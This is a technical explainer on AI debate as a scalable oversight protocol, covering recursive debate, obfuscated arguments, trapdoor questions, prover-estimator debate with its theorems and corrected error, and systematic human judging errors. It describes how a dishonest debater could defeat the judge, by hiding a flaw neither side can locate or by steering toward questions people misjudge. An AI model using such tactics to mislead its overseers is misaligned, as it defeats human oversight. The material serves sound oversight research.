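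In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead measure *debate query complexity*, the fewest bits a judge has to read, from the input and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict. They prove that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, where n is the input's length.

If each of the n input bits can affect the answer, the judge must read at least log n bits. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each position based on the bits already read, has fewer than 2^k positions they could read, and these must include every input bit. Letting the judge make random choices lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

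For an input of a million bits, the minimum cost is around 20 queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give that figure as the cost regardless of how complex the problem is, but their own upper bound depends on the size of the circuit being checked and comes to 43 bits for a trillion gates. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* builds on an older result by Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor, in which the judge inspects a constant number of bits however long the debate is. That count covers only the debate and not the input, so it doesn't contradict the minimum of log n.

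None of these judges uses human opinions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the total. Their method of checking one disputed gate suggests an answer. If that gate were a question for people, the judge would read about 23 bits to find it among a million gates. It would then need one human answer if the answer is certain, about 80 if two thirds of people agree, and at least a few thousand times K² if opinion is evenly divided and the split itself matters.

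## Probability claims in recursive debate and obfuscated arguments

The judge can check a million-step transcript with little work, but only if A can write one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the need for such long reasoning traces a key practical limitation of their 2023 protocol. A model that has learned a rule of thumb from its whole training dataset might apply it in a few steps, but a justification that people could follow might be as long as the dataset.

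In *recursive debate*, A writes only the short argument and breaks a step into smaller ones only if B disputes it. This saves the debaters an enormous amount of writing. But A's probability claims may have to be extremely precise, and A can build a false argument whose error neither debater can find.

### A second oracle for what the debaters know

Brown-Cohen and Irving model recursive debate in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. Besides the oracle H for human judgment, their model has an oracle D for what the debaters know. Both oracles can answer yes, no or "I don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and some that H can't. For example, a debater might recognize fabricated trial data from patterns that no person would notice.

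People still need a way to check D's answers, so the model assumes that a program using only H can reproduce any of them, given enough steps. Suppose A's argument has 1,000 steps that rely on D, and reproducing each answer takes 1,000 steps that people can check. The full transcript would have a million steps, but a recursive debate needs only two transcripts of 1,000 steps each:

1. A writes out the short argument, including D's answers.
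2. B names one answer that is wrong.
3. A writes out the human-checkable steps behind that answer.
4. B names one of these steps that is wrong.
5. V checks that step, using at most one human answer.

With three levels of 1,000 steps, A writes 3,000 steps instead of a billion.

Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that all of an AI system's reasoning has a human-checkable version if any computer can imitate any other with only a polynomial slowdown, as many computer scientists believe. Human judgment is itself a computation, so the human-checkable version would be at most polynomially longer than the original. But they add that the polynomial could be as large as n^100, which would make the full version too long to write. Recursive debate is meant for such cases, because nobody has to write the full version.

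### How errors grow from level to level

Now suppose that human answers are noisy and A states a probability for each claim. V tests a single *leaf*, a claim at the bottom of the tree of claims. Small errors in the leaves can lead to larger errors in the claims above them.

Let ρ be the largest factor by which one level can magnify an error. If the probabilities of all the subclaims are off by at most ε, the probability of the claim they support is off by at most ρε. That claim is a subclaim for the level above, where the error can reach ρ²ε. After h levels, the error at the top can be as large as

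ρ^h · ε.

To keep the top error below a fixed limit, A must give leaf probabilities that are accurate to within order 1/ρ^h. Thus ρ^h plays the same role as K in the protocol without recursion.

In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define ρ for claims that are definitely true or false, and call a bound on ρ *stability*. Their definition allows the errors in different subclaims to be correlated in the most damaging way possible.

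They also describe a decomposition that works for any computation, which is to split the transcript in half and claim that both halves are correct. If each half is wrong with probability ε, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 2ε, so ρ = 2. Getting down to single steps takes h = log₂ T levels, so ρ^h = 2^(log₂ T) = T, the same factor as adding up errors over T steps. Splitting into ten parts doesn't help, because ρ is then 10 and 10^(log₁₀ T) is also T.

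Other trees of the same size magnify errors much less. Twenty levels of halving give about a million leaves and magnify errors by a factor of about a million. Three levels of votes over 99 papers, each with two-thirds support, also give nearly a million leaves, but ρ is 4, so errors grow only by a factor of 64. Keeping the top error below five percentage points requires leaves accurate to about 0.08 points in the voting tree and about 0.000005 points in the halving tree.

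V can't measure a probability that precisely with a reasonable number of human answers. In the halving tree, a true claim needs nearly unanimous support at every leaf, and even then V needs on the order of T answers to detect an error of 1/T, which is as many as it would take to have people judge all T steps. Recursion shortens what A has to write, but it doesn't reduce the number of answers people must give to check a fragile argument.

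### A flaw that neither debater can find

Recursive debate can also fail when every leaf has a definite answer, because B has to name the wrong step and may not know which one it is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows where the flaw is.

Their example uses a large number x, the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's version, A claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into, say, 1,000 intervals, and claims that each one contains no factor. At most two of these 1,000 claims are false. D answers "I don't know" to each, so A can't tell which ones are false either, but A can write "no factor" 1,000 times without knowing.

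B knows from the test that A is wrong, but would have to factor x to name the right interval. If B guesses, A divides the chosen interval into 1,000 smaller ones and makes the same claims again. The debate almost always ends at a true claim, so A wins.

A can't do this in the 2023 protocol because it would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which no computer could finish.

V can't side with B whenever B is sure that a flaw exists, because a dishonest B could say the same about a correct argument. The proof that the quick test works is also long, and A can insist that one of its steps must be wrong. Every step of the honest proof passes a check, but so does almost every step of A's argument, so V would have to check a large share of the steps to tell them apart. As Barnes and Christiano point out, anyone who can make that many checks could have both debaters write out their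 full arguments and skip the debate.

They don't expect factoring itself to defeat debate, since B could probably convince a judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof. They were more worried by physics puzzles, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had studied. Barnes and colleagues describe an earlier case that came up by accident, in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes played both sides. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

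These cases show that people can build such arguments and fail to see through their own. They are weaker evidence that other experts would fail too, because the team had not systematically shown them the arguments.

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, A picks a statement S that is about 50% likely to be true and makes two claims, "S" and "if S, then F". Exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether S is true. To defend either of these claims, call it C, A picks a new statement R and claims "if R, then C" and "if (if R, then C), then C". Both are true if C is true, and exactly one is false if C is false, so exactly one of the four claims at this level is false. After 20 rounds there are about a million claims, and only one is false.

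This is the worst case for errors in the halving tree. B's best estimate is that any given leaf is true with probability 1 − 1/2^h, so A's claim of certainty appears to be off by only 1/2^h. Over h levels the error grows by a factor of 2^h, which lets A claim probability 1 for a conclusion whose probability is 0.

### Small errors everywhere or one large error

A noisy argument can put B in a similar position. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, A claimed that everyone would say yes, when the true probability was 0.9985 at each step. The conclusion was false, but B could not win by challenging any single step. The table compares this with a 1,000-step argument with one hidden flaw and no noise.

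| | Noisy answers | Hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A's claims | Slightly too high at every step | Right at 999 steps, completely wrong at one |
| Chance of a "no" from one person on a random step | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 people answer about the same random step | About 15 say no | Usually nobody says no |
| More computing power for B | Does not help | Could reveal the flaw |

A judge who asks one person about each of a few randomly chosen steps could hardly tell the noisy argument from the flawed one, since almost every answer supports A in both cases. Asking more people about any one step exposes the noisy argument, so V can fix the problem by lowering its tolerance and collecting more answers. This doesn't help at a sound step of the flawed argument, where even a million people would all agree with A.

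The probabilities also mean different things. For a noisy question, the probability is the share of people V might ask who would give a particular answer, and V can measure it. For an interval that may contain a factor, it is B's confidence about a fact that is already settled. Asking more people about the interval can't show whether 99.9% was the right level of confidence, which would require a record of many similar estimates.

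The two kinds of error can also occur together. Barnes and colleagues imagine debaters who can count certain items exactly in short intervals but can only estimate the count in longer ones. A overstates a total by k and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves of the interval. B's estimates are too rough to show which half is wrong, so B picks one at random, and A splits the remaining excess again. The excess halves each round until it is less than one item, so most short intervals have correct counts. If k is 8 and there are 20 rounds of halving, about eight of a million short intervals are wrong, and B has roughly a 1 in 130,000 chance of reaching one.

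A stable argument limits both kinds of error, since neither slightly wrong probabilities nor a few false subclaims can reverse its conclusion. Barnes and Christiano reached a similar view in 2020, concluding that debate is reliable only for arguments small enough that a random search would find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could make them wrong. They also thought that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

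### Why stating confidence doesn't solve the problem

Even if B can't say which step is wrong, it can say how likely each step is to be wrong. Barnes and Christiano let debaters state these probabilities and found that this required two changes to the rules.

Probability claims first required a change in scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever came closer to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The researchers therefore used a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a debater its best average score for stating its true belief, and trained debaters to maximize that score instead of the number of wins.

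Debaters also gave conditional probabilities. When an argument rests on two claims that can't both be true, B doesn't express that the argument fails by giving each claim a probability of 50%. B can express this by giving the first claim 50% and the second 0% conditional on the first being true.

These rules let an honest B state exactly what it believes, but Barnes and Christiano report that obfuscated arguments remain a problem. V can't tell from the conditional 0% where to look for the flaw, and has no quick way to check the number. The scoring rule favors B on average, but in a tree with a million leaves and one flaw, B's advantage comes from the one debate in a million that reaches the flaw. In all the others, an overconfident A scores slightly better, so the signal that is supposed to reward honesty would rarely appear in training.

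The problem also affects true arguments. In two honest physics arguments that they had expanded less than halfway, each tree already had about 30 claims. The largest disagreement at a leaf was between nearly 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they considered unreasonable to expect. Small doubts matter in a long argument. If 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%, so a judge who can't tell 96% from 100% can't tell a sound argument from one that probably fails.

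### Questions with a planted answer

Brown-Cohen and Irving explored a different remedy, in which B shows that A claims to know things it can't know. In the factoring example, B picks two new primes, multiplies them, and cross-examines a copy of A about an interval that contains one of them. B already knows the answer. This secret is called a *trapdoor* because it makes an otherwise infeasible question easy. If the copy answers "no factor", as A did for every interval of x, B can continue the debate on the planted question and win. If the copy answers correctly, B has to name a step in A's original argument instead.

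This requires that B can create questions of the relevant kind together with their answers, and that A can't distinguish the planted questions from those that come up in real debates. If B chose its primes in an unusual way, A could recognize the planted questions and admit ignorance only on those.

A could also answer "I don't know" to every question from B, as a reader objected in the comments on the post. The reply was that this would count against A only if the planted questions were known to be about as hard as the real ones, and that nobody knew how to state this assumption in a useful form. The protocol is therefore unproven, even for questions where planting is easy.

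For some questions, planting is infeasible. Brown-Cohen and Irving give a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, which nobody can feasibly reverse. The task is to take a given string and find a second one such that hashing the two together produces a fixed output, such as all zeros. Anyone can check a solution quickly, but B can't plant one, because finding even one pair that works is infeasible.

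Planting becomes easy if the task is changed slightly to make the target output part of the question. B can then pick both strings at random, compute the output, and use that as the target. A can't tell this target from a random one without B's second string. B's freedom to choose the output seems to be what makes planting easy, but Brown-Cohen and Irving could not turn this into a general rule.

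One attempted rule required each type of problem to come up about as often as its opposite. B could then pick a question and a proposed solution at random, and ask for whichever version of the question the solution satisfies. But the opposite of an easy problem can be infeasible, and the rule would require an honest A to solve both. For example, it is easy to find a route through a network that is shorter than a given length, but infeasible in general to find one that is longer without visiting any point twice.

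Ordinary tasks may often be easier to handle than these examples. If A presents the best plan it has found so far, a B with more computing power may find a better one and show it to V. One suggestion in the discussion under the post is to settle such cases by checking whether the verdict changes when the other debater gets the extra resources. Factoring is harder because a debater who hasn't found a factor has no useful partial progress to show. In prover-estimator debate, the protocol that followed, B assigns the probabilities to A's subclaims and doesn't have to find the flaw or plant a question.

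## Prover-estimator debate: the opponent sets the probabilities

In the earlier protocols, B has to name a flawed step, so it loses if it knows that an argument contains a flaw but not where. In prover-estimator debate, B only has to estimate the probability that each step is wrong, and A then has to show that B has misjudged one of these probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected an error in it in a revision dated July 23, 2026.

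In the corrected version, A, the *prover*, claims an answer to a question and splits the claim into q subclaims, with a fixed rule for combining them. B, the *estimator*, gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims. These probabilities determine each subclaim's *marginal* probability, the chance that it is true regardless of whether the others are true. A then picks one subclaim to pursue and says whether B's probability for it is too high or too low. After h rounds of splitting, a person answers the remaining question.

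Code reviewers work a little like this. A reviewer can often tell from the structure of a long function that it probably has a bug, without finding the bug. The reviewer says so, and the programmer responds with tests. If the programmer doesn't know where the bugs are either, they can't tell which of the reviewer's doubts are unjustified.

### The rewards, round by round

Whatever A earns, B pays. The size of the rewards depends on r = 1/ρ, where ρ limits how strongly errors about subclaims can change the verdict on the claim they support. A debate goes as follows:

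1. A answers yes or no. B states the probability p that the correct answer is yes. A trusted random draw then gives yes with probability p, and A earns r^(h+1) if the draw matches its answer.
2. A says whether B's probability p for the current claim is too low (+1), too high (−1) or about right (0). A splits the claim, and B gives its probabilities for the subclaims.
3. A random draw from B's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and the combining rule turns the result into a verdict of 1 or 0. A earns r^k · (its direction) · (verdict − p), where k counts down from h to 1.
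4. A picks a subclaim, and B's marginal probability for it becomes the new p. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until k has reached 1.
5. In the last round, A again gives a direction, a person answers the remaining question with 1 or 0, and A earns (its direction) · (answer − p).

The average verdict in step 3 is the probability that B's new numbers imply for the claim. So A earns reward in the middle rounds by showing that B has contradicted itself, and in the last round by showing that B disagrees with people. The person reads evidence from a copy of A that has seen nothing else of the debate, so A can't adapt the evidence to the direction it has bet on.

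For example, suppose A claims that a short argument is correct, and it is. In a single round, A splits the argument into two halves that must both be correct, so ρ = 2 and r = 1/2. If B is truthful and gives the claim a probability of 1, A earns r² = 0.25 at the start and nothing afterwards.

Now suppose B says 0.9 instead. A's average reward at the start falls to 0.225. To stay consistent, B must account for the missing 0.1, so it says that the first half alone is wrong with probability 0.05 and the second half alone with probability 0.05. A picks a half, says that B's 0.95 for that half is too low, and earns 0.05 when the person confirms it. A's total is 0.275, so B loses 0.025 by lying. If B instead calls both halves certain after saying 0.9, A earns ½ · (1 − 0.9) = 0.05 for the contradiction, and the total is the same.

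Suppose the argument is false because one half is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. B gives the claim a probability of 0, then says, consistently, that exactly one of the halves is wrong and either is equally likely to be the wrong one. Whichever half A picks and whichever way it bets, it has an equal chance of winning or losing 0.5. A therefore earns nothing on average, and B doesn't have to find the flaw.

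### Uncertainty about a fact

In the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a probability of 0.7 meant that seven in ten people would answer yes. In prover-estimator debate, every subclaim is either true or false, and the oracle is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer to the same question. A probability of 0.7 instead describes B's knowledge about whether a subclaim is true.

Two honest estimators can therefore give different probabilities for the same subclaim. One that has read the library's source code might assign 0.99 and another 0.7, without either being mistaken. If the probabilities were frequencies of human answers, at most one of the two estimates could be right.

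B's probabilities can be tested only over many estimates. About 70% of the subclaims to which B gives 0.7 should be true, but that alone isn't enough. If B gave 0.5 to every statement and its opposite, half of them would be true, but a well-informed A could pick the true ones and win every bet. So B's probabilities also have to be accurate within any group of subclaims that A can pick out.

This demands much less of the debaters. The 2023 protocol required honest debaters to predict human answers to within a fraction of a percentage point, whereas here B only has to avoid errors that A can detect.

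### What a noisy human would do to the last round

Suppose the person in the last round is drawn at random from a pool in which 70% would say yes. A's average reward is then (its direction) · (0.7 − p), where p is the probability B stated. A single random answer therefore gives an unbiased reward for the gap between p and the true frequency. If B states 0.7, A's average reward is zero in either direction.

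Prover-estimator debate seems to avoid the need for a sample of 20 million answers, or even the 4,000 needed with better margins. The judge in the 2023 protocol needed a large sample because it had to decide within one debate whether a number was accurate, while prover-estimator debate only needs rewards that are right on average.

But the theorem assumes a deterministic oracle, and its proof fails with a noisy one. The honest A in the proof says "too low" whenever the correct answer is yes. If B states a probability of 1 and only 70% of people say yes, A loses 0.3 on average, far more than it can gain elsewhere. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a true claim gains A only 1/4⁴ = 1/256, so A has a net loss on average once more than one person in 256 says no to the final question A picks.

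A could do better by predicting the human frequencies and choosing its direction based on them. But then the claims above the last question would no longer have definite truth values either, so the definition of stability, which assumes definite answers, would have to change. The other half of the theorem looks easier to extend, because the lemma behind it already allows the truth to be random.

A simple fix is to poll people in the last round and use the majority answer. If at least two thirds of the pool agree on every such question, a poll of about 140 people gives the wrong majority less than once in 2,500 debates, about a tenth of the error rate A can tolerate. Each debate then needs about 140 human answers instead of one. As with the earlier polls, this helps only where opinion isn't close to evenly divided.

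### Stability

Let f be the rule that combines the subclaims, and let z* be their true answers. In the revision, f is *ρ-stable* at z* if, for every ε and every way of assigning probabilities to combinations of answers in which each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε,

P[f(z) ≠ f(z*)] ≤ ρ · ε.

B may coordinate its errors to do the most damage, so ρ is 2 for two halves that must both be correct and q for q such parts.

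Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a majority vote in which two thirds of the subclaims are true, for which ρ = 4. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion. To overturn it, B must claim that 17 of the 66 are wrong at the same time. If B gives this a total probability of 0.1, spread evenly over all groups of 17, each supporting paper is wrong with probability 0.1 · 17/66, or about 0.026. A 2.6% doubt about each paper then becomes a 10% doubt about the conclusion, larger by a factor of 66/17, or about 3.9. This factor approaches 4 as the number of papers grows.

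Even if all 99 papers support the conclusion, ρ is about 2, because B can claim that a random 50 of them fail together. ρ is never below 1 unless the conclusion doesn't depend on the subclaims. If some set of errors would overturn the conclusion, B can claim that all of them happen together with probability ε.

The Lipschitz constant K measures a similar kind of fragility, but for the whole program at once and without coordination between the errors. K was close to 6 for the earlier vote with two-thirds support, where a shift of 1/6 for every voter was enough to produce a tie. Here ρ is 4 because a third of the papers already count as a definite no and can't fall any further, so the other two thirds must fall by 1/4 to produce a tie.

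The two conditions also protect against different mistakes. In the 2023 protocol, a judge who assumes too low a K may accept a false claim, whereas in prover-estimator debate, too low a ρ can only harm an honest A. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety.

### Theorem 6.1

The theorem covers questions for which either answer, when correct, has an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. In the corrected version it has two parts:

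- **Completeness.** Suppose that, except on a fraction γ of questions, A knows the answer to every subclaim in its argument, and that, again except on a fraction γ, every split is ρ-stable. Then on all but a fraction 2γ of questions, an honest A earns at least 1/ρ^(h+1) on average, whatever B does and however much computing power it has.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy of A and every η > 0, there is a B against which A earns on average at most P[A answers correctly]/ρ^(h+1) + η. This B is a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · h²/η²) that can consult A at every gate, where n is the length of the question.

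The soundness part averages over both questions and random draws, so a false answer may still do well on some particular question. Under this theorem, A's average reward rises with the share of its answers that are correct, whereas Theorem 6.2 of the 2023 paper gives a verdict that is right three times in five. An A that is always wrong gets at most η, and one that is right nine times in ten can get about nine tenths of the full reward.

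A second theorem uses this to describe what training should aim for. Suppose A commits to a strategy, anticipating that B will play its best response (a *Stackelberg equilibrium*). If η is ε/ρ^(h+1) and both sides play optimally to within the same margin, A answers a fraction of less than 5ε of the questions wrongly.

A can lose about 1 on a question where its argument is unstable or it is wrong about a subclaim, so the frequency of such questions has to be much smaller than the reward. With ρ = 4, three levels and ε = 0.01, each kind of failure can be allowed in only about one in 25,000 questions.

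Because B has to respond to A's current strategy, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating B several times for each update of A. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried this on questions about long texts, updating B five times for each update of A, and report that the models settled into degenerate strategies instead of truthful ones. Their test provides little evidence about the theorem because the models had only one billion parameters, B sometimes failed to state a valid probability before training, and B's training rewarded calibration instead of the protocol's payoffs. They also tested the 2025 version.

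### Why a false claim earns almost nothing

To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix A's strategy and construct a B that A can't beat. B starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Suppose A says "too low" on some subclaims that B gives a probability of 0.5, and 60% of them are true. The construction then adds a step in which B consults A about each new subclaim and raises the probability if A would say "too low".

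The construction repeats this correction until no test built from A's choices can distinguish B's probabilities from the true answers with an advantage of more than δ. By a standard result about gradient descent, this takes at most on the order of 2^q/δ² corrections. B's probabilities are then *indistinguishable* from the truth for A, though they may be far from it. If A recognizes the flaw in its own argument, its choices reveal this and B uses them. Otherwise, B can leave its doubt spread over all the places where the flaw might be.

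A can then gain at most about 2δ in each round, so a small enough δ keeps the total below η. A's only other reward comes at the start, for matching B's estimate. Since A can't tell that estimate from the truth, it matches the estimate about as often as it matches the truth, which gives the term P[A answers correctly]/ρ^(h+1).

This construction proves that a suitable B exists, but nobody can run it, because every correction compares B with the true answers, and finding those may take exponential time. Experiments are needed to tell whether training would find such a B.

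The argument also works only if B has access to what A knows. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that introduces the protocol, Irving warns that if A is a stronger or very different model, it may find arguments that B can't defend itself against. He suggests using similar models and letting B see A's reasoning or context.

### Why a true claim earns its reward

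In the completeness proof, A always bets on the truth and always pursues the subclaim on which B's marginal probability is furthest off. Let e_(h+1) be B's error about the original question, and let e_k be its largest error about the subclaims in round k. Compared with telling the truth, B's average gain is at most:

- r^(h+1) · e_(h+1) at the start, because A is less likely to match the draw;
- r^k · (ρ · e_k − e_(k+1)) in round k, because stability limits the error in the verdict to ρ · e_k, while A collects the error e_(k+1) that B has already committed to;
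- −e_1 in the last round, where the human answer exposes whatever error is left.

Since r = 1/ρ, the gain in round k equals r^(k−1) · e_k − r^k · e_(k+1). When we add the rounds, each error appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and nearly everything cancels. The rounds from h down to 1 add up to e_1 − r^h · e_(h+1), and the last round removes e_1. This leaves

r^(h+1) · e_(h+1) − r^h · e_(h+1) = −(r^h − r^(h+1)) · e_(h+1).

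This is never positive, so B can't gain by lying, and B loses if it lies about the original question and ρ is above 1. In the example with two halves, the formula gives a loss of (1/2 − 1/4) · 0.1 = 0.025, which matches what B lost. The first term of the published sum, which is for the last round, reads ε₀ where it should read −ε₁ (the paper's symbol for e_1), but the result is correct.

The calculation also explains why the rewards grow by a factor of ρ from each round to the next. B can shrink its error by that factor at every level and still look consistent. If the rewards stayed the same size, B could lie at the top level and take the penalty at the bottom level, where its error is smallest.

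### What the guarantee costs

An honest A's average reward is 1/ρ^(h+1), which is 1/256 for three levels of votes with ρ = 4. The final payoff can be as large as 1, so this average is a small difference between much larger wins and losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^h debates to get a useful signal, compared with q^h if B picks subclaims at random. For votes over 99 papers, this is 64 debates instead of 970,000. The figure of 64 is probably too low when B ends the debate uncertain, with a last probability near one half. Each debate's reward is then about plus or minus one half, and it takes about 16,000 debates for the standard error of the average to fall to 1/256.

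B's computation grows much faster. The factor 2^(3q) appears because B has to handle all 2^q combinations of answers. With nine subclaims, the factor is about 134 million. With 99, it has 90 digits, so the B in the proof could not carry out the vote over 99 papers that controls errors so well. This growth is easy to miss because the theorem treats q as a constant.

The bound on B's circuit also grows with depth, at least as fast as ρ^(2h), because η has to be smaller than 1/ρ^(h+1). The full argument has q^h steps at the bottom, so by this bound recursion saves work at large depths only if ρ is less than √q. Halving an argument doesn't meet this condition, since ρ = 2 and √2 is about 1.4. Neither does a vote over nine subclaims of which six are true, since ρ = 3 and √9 is also 3. If all nine are true, ρ falls to 1.8 and deeper trees do save work, but they need more than 18 levels to offset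 the factor of 134 million.

These figures come from an upper bound, and a trained B might need far less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how large B's circuit has to be.

### The error in the 2025 version

The June 2025 preprint used conditional probabilities, whereas the revision uses marginal ones. In the preprint, B gave its probabilities one subclaim at a time, and a random draw settled each subclaim before B moved to the next. B's probability for the second subclaim could therefore depend on the result of the first draw, and A could carry that probability into the next round.

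In the argument with one wrong half, B knows that one half is wrong but not which, so it gives the first half a probability of 0.5. If the draw makes the first half true, B has to give the second half a probability of 0. If the draw makes the first half false, B has to give the second half a probability of 1. But the draw is a coin toss, unrelated to which half is really wrong. A can pick the second half and bet against B's certainty. A wins 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise loses nothing, so it earns 0.5 on average for defending a false claim that it doesn't understand either.

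If B gave the second half a probability of 0.5 whatever the draw, its numbers would imply that both halves are correct with probability 1/4. B has called the whole argument false, so A would collect a reward for the contradiction. With marginal probabilities, B can say that exactly one half is wrong and still give each half a probability of 0.5.

The old definition of stability had a related gap. It covered only estimators whose conditional probabilities were *all* close to the truth. Suppose B gives a one-in-ten chance that all the evidence fails together. Once the draw makes the first piece fail, B gives every other piece a probability of 0, which is as far from the truth as possible, so the definition excluded this B. This exclusion let the preprint assume ρ = 1/2, meaning that doubt shrinks from the subclaims to the conclusion. Once B can coordinate its errors, ρ is at least 1.

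Li and Xun, who also wrote *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, appear to have made the correction. The revision acknowledges funding for a "JL" and a "ZX", and it shows that its new stability condition is the same as a limit on fractional block sensitivity, the measure their own paper relies on. The table lists the main changes.

| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that A carries into the next round | Conditional on earlier random draws | Marginal |
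| Stability in the theorem | ρ = 1/2, for errors up to a fixed ε | Any ρ, for errors of any size |
| Ratio r between rewards | ε(1 − ρ)/4 | 1/ρ |
| Reward for a true claim | (1 − ε)/n | 1/ρ^(h+1) |
| Exponential factor in B's circuit | 2^(2q) | 2^(3q) |

### Correct arguments that earn too little

An honest A can still lose reward when its argument is correct but fragile. Suppose an argument splits into ten parts at each of three levels, giving 1,000 steps that must all be correct, and they are. The judge has set the rewards for ρ = 4. B says that the conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one of the ten top-level parts is wrong, without saying which, so each part has a 0.9 probability of being correct. B then divides each part's 0.1 chance of error equally among its ten smaller parts, giving each a probability of 0.99. At the last level, each step has a probability of 0.999. B never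 contradicts itself, and the human answer at the end earns A only 0.001, instead of the 1/256 (about 0.004) that a stable argument would guarantee.

Setting ρ = 10 restores the guarantee but reduces the reward for honesty to 1/10,000, which is a weaker signal than the judge would get from checking one of the 1,000 steps at random.

The 2025 preprint suggested making fragile arguments stable by supporting each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and taking majority votes among them. John von Neumann used this idea to build reliable circuits out of unreliable parts. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent, so someone has to establish this by other means.

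Under the corrected definition, the votes no longer help even if the evidence is independent. Suppose each of ten necessary parts rests on a unanimous vote over many pieces of evidence. B can claim that one of the ten parts is wrong because just over half of its evidence failed together. On B's account, each piece has only about a 1/20 chance of being wrong, so ρ has risen from 10 to about 20. A may know that this joint failure is absurd, but it can challenge only one piece at a time. Polls reduced K in the 2023 protocol because the Lipschitz condition doesn't allow coordinated errors across separate answers.

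Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the result shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether such arguments are a problem. She thinks the difficulty was always completeness, since a judge who rejects every argument that might be obfuscated also rejects some correct ones. Prover-estimator debate rewards the correct arguments that are stable, but she doesn't think it solves her original examples.

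Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that fragile arguments mostly belong to fields such as mathematics, where a computer could check a formal proof, leaving debate to handle claims that rest on noisy evidence. They leave open whether a better protocol could work without stability. Li and colleagues' lower bound for checking fragile arguments suggests that no protocol could do this efficiently when human judgment is a black box.

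## Human answers that are wrong on average

Suppose a trial in the caffeine review is sound, but 80% of experts call it flawed because they all learned the same outdated rule about sample sizes. In the 2023 protocol, A passes the judge's test by claiming 80%. If A knows the trial is sound and claims 0%, A loses because the judge's sample will be close to 80%. Collecting more answers doesn't help. With 20 million answers, the judge knows the share of yes answers to within about a hundredth of a percentage point, but that share is still 80 points from the correct value of 0%.

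When human answers are wrong on average, they contain a *systematic error*, which more sampling doesn't correct. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the causes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight.

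Polling makes programs less sensitive to random errors, but it increases the error rate when most experts make the same mistake. A single expert judges the sound trial correctly 20% of the time, while the majority of five experts is right only 6% of the time.

A small K doesn't help much either, even if we compare the human oracle with an ideal one that always answers correctly. The bound is K times the largest error on any question, so a single error of 0.8 with K = 5 gives a bound of 4, which is useless because a probability can't change by more than 1.

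### Mistakes on a few questions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 6.2 only partly deals with fallible human judgment. They leave open whether debate can work if the oracle is wrong on an arbitrary set of questions of limited size, or on a randomly selected set.

Suppose a program asks people 1,000 questions, they get ten wrong, and the output depends entirely on one question, such as whether the statistical model is appropriate. If the errors are random, there is only a 1% chance that they include that question, but if they can fall anywhere, a guarantee has to cover the case where people get it wrong.

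Random errors become much more dangerous when a debater can seek them out. Suppose people misjudge a random 1% of all possible wordings of a question, and A can predict which ones. If A writes the question and tries 500 wordings, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that people misjudge. If the program instead chose five wordings at random and took the majority answer, it would be wrong only about once in 100,000 questions. But real mistakes usually concern a topic rather than a wording, and experts who believe the outdated rule about sample sizes will apply it however the program words the question.

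B can also steer the debate toward a step that people would judge wrongly. In the protocol for definite answers, suppose A writes the correct answer at all 1,000 steps, but people would get one of them wrong. A random check would find that step once in 1,000 tries, but B can name it every time and win. To avoid losing, A has to write the wrong answer that people would give, and the rest of the computation then builds on it.

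### Letting B overrule some answers

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving proposes a way for debate to tolerate such mistakes. He starts with a program that would be safe if human answers had no errors, or perhaps only random ones. He then assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Other methods might handle errors that researchers can already locate.

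Under the new rule, B chooses a set of questions to reject, making up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate needs a human answer to one of these questions, B can replace that answer with any other.

This helps B defeat false claims. If people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, B can reject exactly those questions and supply the correct answers. The program then runs as if people made no mistakes. In the caffeine review, B would reject questions about small trials that experts wrongly call flawed.

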